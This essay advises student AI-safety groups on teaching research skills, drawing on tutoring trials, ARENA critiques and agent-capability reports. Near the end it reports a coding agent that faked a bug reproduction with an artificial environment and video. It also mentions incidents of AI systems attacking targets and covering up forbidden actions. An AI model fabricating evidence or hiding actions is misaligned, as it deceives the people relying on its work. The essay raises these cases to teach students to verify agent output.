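Unrestricted access to an AI tutor can be better for learning than restricted access. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied a textbook for an exam with a cash incentive. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own.

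A student group probably doesn't need elaborate software either. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people using a purpose-built learning environment gained 0.56 standard deviations more than people using a plain assistant. Their advantage over people using a language model told to act as a teacher was only 0.34, and the confidence interval included zero. Asking an ordinary model to teach may therefore provide much of the benefit.

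For student groups, these results are most encouraging about established material, such as how transformers work or the statistics behind a confidence interval, because all the tests had known answers. A good explanation from an AI tutor could help someone understand a new paper, but none of these trials tested whether students became better at judging one.

### Learning to code with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment much like one evening of a coding track. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

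Programmers who had the AI assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who didn't, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

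The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
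| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Even so, the table gives reason to be wary of repeatedly asking the assistant to fix code, which can seem harmless. The people who did this worked hard and took longer than anyone else, but learned the least.

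The participants were told to finish as fast as they could, and most had years of coding experience. Students in a coding track have a stronger reason to learn, but they are often less experienced and more likely to get stuck without help. The assistant was also much weaker than today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expected an even greater loss from tools that don't require people to write questions.

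Other experiments also suggest that how people use an AI assistant matters. Fan describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Here too, people chose how to use the assistant, so the type of use may not have caused the difference.

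*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial in an introductory programming course in which brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. This doesn't prove that they learned more. A coding track could combine such a lesson with a rule that the AI assistant may explain an error, but the student has to fix it.

### When learning feels worse

Programmers who worked without AI in the Trio experiment correctly said they had learned more, but students' impressions are not always so reliable. In 2019, Deslauriers and colleagues published an experiment on introductory physics classes at Harvard. They randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or to an active class, in which students tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for a second topic.

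Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active classes, but felt they had learned less, by a similar margin. A fluent lecture is easy to follow, and people can mistake that ease for understanding, while in an active class they notice what they can't do yet.

Both types of class had an expert instructor, so the experiment does not show that students learn well without one. It does make feedback forms and skill ratings such as ARENA's hard to trust. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose while students' satisfaction with their courses did not change detectably. AI could have the opposite effect and lead students to overestimate how much they have learned. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a study of 26,000 Chinese students in which the researchers warned that AI can create a deceptive sense of fluency. That study compared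 AI users with non-users, so the users' lower scores may have other causes.

Student organisers depend heavily on voluntary attendance, so they have a strong reason to keep the sessions people like. If they drop the sessions where everyone struggled at the whiteboard and keep the ones with an excellent speaker, their ratings may improve while participants learn less.

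## What mentors and former participants say is still missing

Researchers who once took these courses and people who supervise new researchers describe five gaps. Students get little practice designing experiments, lack practical engineering skills, believe results too easily, follow outdated reading lists, and are often not told when a project is going badly. Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who work on interpretability or took ARENA, so it is less clear what students of scalable oversight lack.

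### Designing experiments

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* is by a research manager at MATS who has also taken or taught courses at ARENA, ARBOx, SPAR, BlueDot and elsewhere. It probably dates from the winter of 2025–26, because an ARENA organiser's reply cites the report on the autumn 2025 round but neither of the later reports.

The research manager argues that ARENA doesn't teach what new researchers most need to learn, which is how to decide what to test and how to test it. Its exercises are small, have a right answer and come with tests. In the exercise on induction heads, for example, the notebook specifies the input, repeated random words, and the positions to examine. Someone who started with only the question "How does this model continue patterns?" would have to think of using random text, invent a score, and decide what result would count against their idea.

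The former participant who doubted that the exercises had improved their research has since completed MATS. They thought most of the really valuable material would fit into a week. For them, the hard parts of research were taste, experimental design and asking the right questions. They also knew of many excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything like the exercises.

This is one person's recollection, and people who already have a technical skill can forget where they learned it. The researchers who skipped the exercises presumably learned to code somewhere else, so the comment is better evidence that exercises are not enough than that students can skip them.

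Research taste is slow to learn because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) suggests that beginners not worry about taste at first and instead "cheat" by making a small extension to a published paper or getting a question from a mentor. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows. A student group without an expert can still extend a paper, since the original researchers have already judged the question worth asking.

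### The proposal for research sprints

The research manager would replace ARENA's exercises with four one-week projects, after an optional week of preparation.

| Week | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0 | Research tools, project management and working with others |
| 1 | Interpretability |
| 2 | Evaluations |
| 3 | Training models to have a particular fault, so that researchers can study it |
| 4 | A topic of the participant's choice, or work on open-source software |

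Applicants would take an automated test on the existing notebooks. People from programmes such as MATS would each mentor for a week, which would also give them practice. Participants would have to share their results, so other programmes could judge the work itself. The research manager also outlines a university version, a one-week interpretability sprint for people who score 80% on 30 questions about four notebooks.

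One commenter worried that the entry requirement would take too long to meet, since someone who spent one day every two weeks on a notebook would need most of a year. At that pace, all 33 of ARENA's exercise sets would take 66 weeks, but the five days of material that the self-study guide recommends would take only ten weeks. The research manager also thinks people can get most of the value from a subset. As an ARENA participant, the manager had seen only two of the five large interpretability notebooks, but was later able to help teach the interpretability week by skimming the others.

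James, the ARENA organiser, doubted that enough people would get through the notebooks on their own to fill such a programme. This matters less for a student group, because it can run a coding track and then hold a sprint for those who finish.

Staffing is a bigger problem. The research manager hoped that sprints would need no teaching assistants, but James expected them to need more, at least for people early in their training. Another commenter pointed out that participants who change subject every week will run into software problems that take hours to fix, or get stuck with no idea what to try next. Optional projects without mentors mostly came to nothing at UBC and Georgia Tech, which supports this objection. The research manager also argued that sprints would be easier to expand, but later said this was not an important feature of the proposal.

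James also thought the field already had many research programmes and relatively few that teach skills. Lester, of ARBOx, was very keen on the sprints, but as a next step after a course like ARENA. James even expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective than four weeks of exercises for people who already knew the material. The remaining disagreement was mostly about who attends ARENA. The research manager believed most participants could already do a solid sprint when they arrived. Nobody has compared the two approaches, and both sides acknowledged that doing so would be hard.

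Members of student groups usually have less experience than ARENA's participants, so the argument for starting with exercises is stronger for them. ARBOx already does this, with seven taught days followed by three for a project. In a ten-week coding track with four-hour meetings, the same split would leave 12 hours for the project, or about two working days.

### How soon to start a project

Nanda would have beginners start projects much earlier than most student groups do.

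| Stage | Length | What beginners do |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month | Build a small transformer, learn a few core techniques, read some papers |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Throwaway projects of one to five days each |
| Longer projects | Open-ended | Sprints of one to two weeks, with a decision after each on whether to continue |

The core techniques include copying activity from one run of a model into another, and training a simple classifier to read information from activations. Nanda thinks people should be able to code these themselves on a model like GPT-2 Small. Anything else can wait until a project requires it.

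Nanda mainly warns against spending months reading before writing any code. A recent graduate recognised the problem and described following links between pieces of advice that each recommended something different, and getting much less done as a result. Nanda thought a weekend project would teach someone more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading.

Nanda's timetable needs some adjustment for students. If the month means about 30 hours a week, it comes to roughly 130 hours. A student with one free four-hour evening a week would need almost eight months for that, and more than seven weeks for a five-day project. Student groups should probably start with one-day projects, which fit into a Saturday. Nanda also recommends spending at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong, which a group can do together.

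Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. Scalable oversight is probably harder to learn alone. In a debate experiment, for example, students may need to run and score many debates before they can tell whether a change made a difference.

### Engineering without supplied tests

ARENA's participants learn to write and train networks in PyTorch, but *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* and its comments list many practical skills that they have no time to practise. The exercises usually supply the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how much the network adjusts at each step. Participants therefore don't learn to tune these settings or to tell whether a bad one is causing a problem. They also get little practice in collecting and cleaning data, choosing graphics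 cards and managing shared computers.

Suppose a student trains a small model on 500 labelled sentences and it doesn't improve. Each update to the model may be too small, or the labels may have slipped down a row in the spreadsheet. The graph of training progress could look much the same in both cases, and the student has no ready-made test to tell them apart. A sensible first step is to train on ten sentences, which the model should be able to memorise. If it can't at any reasonable setting, the code probably has a bug. If it can, the student should check some of the labels against their sentences, because a model can memorise wrong labels too.

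Choosing a graphics card also takes some arithmetic. Loading a model with a billion parameters takes about 2 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Training the whole model in a standard way takes at least 16 gigabytes, because the computer stores four numbers for each parameter (its value, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages) at four bytes each. A student with a 12-gigabyte card can therefore study the model but not train it this way. A student who doesn't know this may spend an afternoon trying to fix the resulting errors.

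The proposed Week 0 would cover much of this, including how to estimate computing needs and how to run an AI agent's code where it can't damage anything else. In the alternative fourth week, participants would work with the maintainers of open-source packages, who could reject poor code. The research manager listed a cheap pilot as a possible next step, so neither idea had been tried yet.

Beginners can also avoid some of these problems. A commenter on Nanda's guide advised people without much machine-learning experience to avoid large training runs, because mistakes are expensive and each attempt takes a long time. The commenter added that employers value people who can manage such runs, so students may eventually have to learn this elsewhere, such as in a professor's lab.

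### A convincing explanation that fails a control

Nanda warns that feeling certain about a result is very different from being right, and that new researchers often become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones. One of the guide's starter exercises shows how this can happen. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model, and subtracts the average sad activation from the average happy one. The student then adds this difference to the small model's activations while it generates text, which should raise the happiness rating that another language model gives the text.

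The direction the student found may represent excitement rather than happiness if the happy prompts were full of exclamation marks and the sad ones were quiet. The student could check this with a second set of prompts, half excited and half calm, all about neutral subjects such as train timetables. Here are some made-up ratings out of 10, with every added direction scaled to the same size.

| Direction added | Average happiness rating |
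|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Happy minus sad | 7.0 |
| Random | 4.4 |
| Excited minus calm, neutral subjects | 6.8 |

The last row undermines the explanation, because excitement without any happy content raises the rating almost as much. The first direction may mostly represent excitement, or the rater may mistake excitement for happiness. The student could test whether happiness has any effect of its own by repeating the experiment with happy and sad prompts that are equally calm.

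A reader could easily miss this if the student had published only the first three rows, because the write-up would include a control and the explanation would pass it. But the control, a random direction, only rules out that any push of that size makes the text happier. To spot the problem, the reader has to ask what else differed between the two sets of prompts, and the easiest way to find out is to read them.

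Experienced researchers have found similar problems in published work. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, criticised the way researchers reported results for sparse autoencoders, the tools that separate a model's activations into simpler features. To test one, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. A common score compares this with setting the activations to zero:

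(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Suppose it is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 13.0 with the activations set to zero. The score is then 9.7 divided by 10, or 97%. That doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured nearly everything, because setting activations to zero damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction would score well.

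Bushnaq suggested asking how much computing it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. If a model trained with a tenth of the computing also had a loss of 3.3, the reconstruction would have lost the equivalent of 90% of the original computing. Bushnaq estimated that the best autoencoders of the time typically did at least that much damage, and thought many people outside the field didn't realise this. Another researcher, leogao, agreed that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers.

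Nanda replied that the right comparison with smaller models is hard to work out, and that researchers didn't really know how to judge an autoencoder's quality. Student groups therefore can't rely on a standard checklist, but they can routinely ask what a percentage is a percentage of and what score a crude method would get.

### Reading lists that age

By September 2025, Nanda thought the papers making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including some of Nanda's own, were a fad that was nearly over. Newcomers often work on such topics because they are catching up on the literature and don't know that researchers have moved on.

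Whole teams have changed their aims too. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, was a co-author.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

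Lindsey gives several reasons. One is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. Another is that Anthropic has to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and it needs to know what the model was "thinking".

A student who read only older papers could spend a term trying to explain every part of a small model without knowing that both teams had largely turned to other problems. The skills learned would still be useful, because the monitoring tools Lindsey describes read a model's activations directly.

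Tools can become outdated within months. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had published an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that discards many of the noisy measurements that made the original's results less clear. It can replace the original without changes to the rest of a user's code. A syllabus written that summer would have taught the older version, but a student who understood that version could switch quickly.

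A group can stay current by choosing only recent papers, as the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab in Denmark did for its spring 2026 reading group. It scheduled papers for nine of its ten dates and left one open. But the lab's members do research in the field, which helps them choose. Student groups could use older papers to practise criticism and recent ones to choose projects. Before each term, an organiser could also ask a researcher which topics on the reading list they would no longer work on.

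Nanda doesn't think beginners should worry much about novelty. Most new papers turn out not to matter, and a throwaway project on an old topic teaches the same skills. Novelty becomes important when someone plans to spend months on a question or publish the answer.

### Nobody to say that a question is poor

Another reader of Nanda's guide asked how a beginner can tell, before running any experiments, whether a question is new or the answer is already obvious. Nanda replied that this takes research taste, and that beginners should ignore the problem and concentrate on learning to do anything at all. That advice is reasonable for a two-day project, but a student team that spends a whole term on one question can lose much more time.

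Nanda was surprised by how much a weekly meeting with a supervisor helped, and thinks a mentor can be especially useful in pressing people to drop a direction that isn't working. For people without a mentor, Nanda suggests fixed rules. They should try another approach if two hours of work have taught them nothing, and can choose another problem if two or three approaches lead nowhere. At the end of each sprint, they should stop unless the project seems truly promising.

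Student teams could adopt these rules without an expert, but a team that meets for two hours a week should apply them by hours worked, not calendar weeks. The rules also can't be used to judge whether a question is worth answering, since a team can produce a new graph every hour while working on a question that isn't useful.

Students can get some criticism from language models, though it tends to be too polite. Nanda suggests pretending that someone else wrote the work and asking for help in giving that person direct feedback. This should reveal unclear reasoning and missing controls. It is less clear that students can use a model to judge whether a question is worth a month of work. Not every human mentor can judge this either, and Nanda warns that many have poor taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability.

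Groups could also use their existing contacts differently. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative found that when speakers explained their own technical papers, the talks were very narrow and audiences struggled to follow them. A visiting researcher might help more by spending the hour criticising three student proposals. The organisers already hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people. If former members who now do research had one conversation a month about a project, teams would hear sooner when they should drop one.

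### What coding agents leave to learn

The former ARENA participant who found that the exercises hadn't transferred to research also thought coding agents had made them less necessary. Much of the notebooks consists of low-level details, which the participant thought students could now fairly safely leave to an agent. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in MATS fellows between 2024 and 2025 and attributes a good part of it to better language models.

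Agents have improved a lot since then. OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that more hours of work don't necessarily produce proportionally more science.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) measures how much OpenAI's agents finish. The results show rapid improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

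| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise over time doesn't measure ability alone.

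An ARENA notebook takes a person about a day, but it is probably much easier for an agent than these research tasks because it comes with clear instructions and tests. Student projects are harder because they usually involve several steps that all have to work. If an agent had a 46% chance of completing each of three independent steps, it would complete all three without help only about 10% of the time. That may be too pessimistic for a small project, but students should still expect to step in. eWeek reports that more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention.

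OpenAI also still relies on people for the skills that mentors say students lack. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its human researchers still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. For a student with similar tools, the scarce skills would be defining the task well and deciding whether to believe the result.

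Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how badly an agent can mislead someone who doesn't check its work. In 2025, Luu asked an agent to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something seemed off, so Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake the bug. The next change it named was correct, and Luu still thought the agent had saved a lot of time.

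Luu caught the fake by knowing how to reproduce the bug without the agent. A student who asks an agent to replicate a paper also needs to be able to check the result without it, because a graph that matches the published one could come from invented data or from code that copies the expected numbers. The student should be able to trace a point on the graph back to the model's activations, recalculate it, and predict how shuffling the labels would change the result.

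Checking an agent's code requires some low-level knowledge, but probably less than the full set of notebooks covers. Someone who has built one transformer and one induction-head detector can check much of that code. They are also less likely to pass every error back to the assistant and learn little, a habit seen in trials of AI help. After building those two, reviewing faulty code may be better practice than writing another standard layer.

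A coding track could spend an evening on this. The facilitator asks an agent for a working replication and plants three faults in it, such as measuring attention one position too early, testing on the training data and leaving out a control. Members get the code and the graph, and have an hour to decide whether they believe the result. Because the facilitator knows what the faults are, the group can find out how many members missed, even with no expert in the room.
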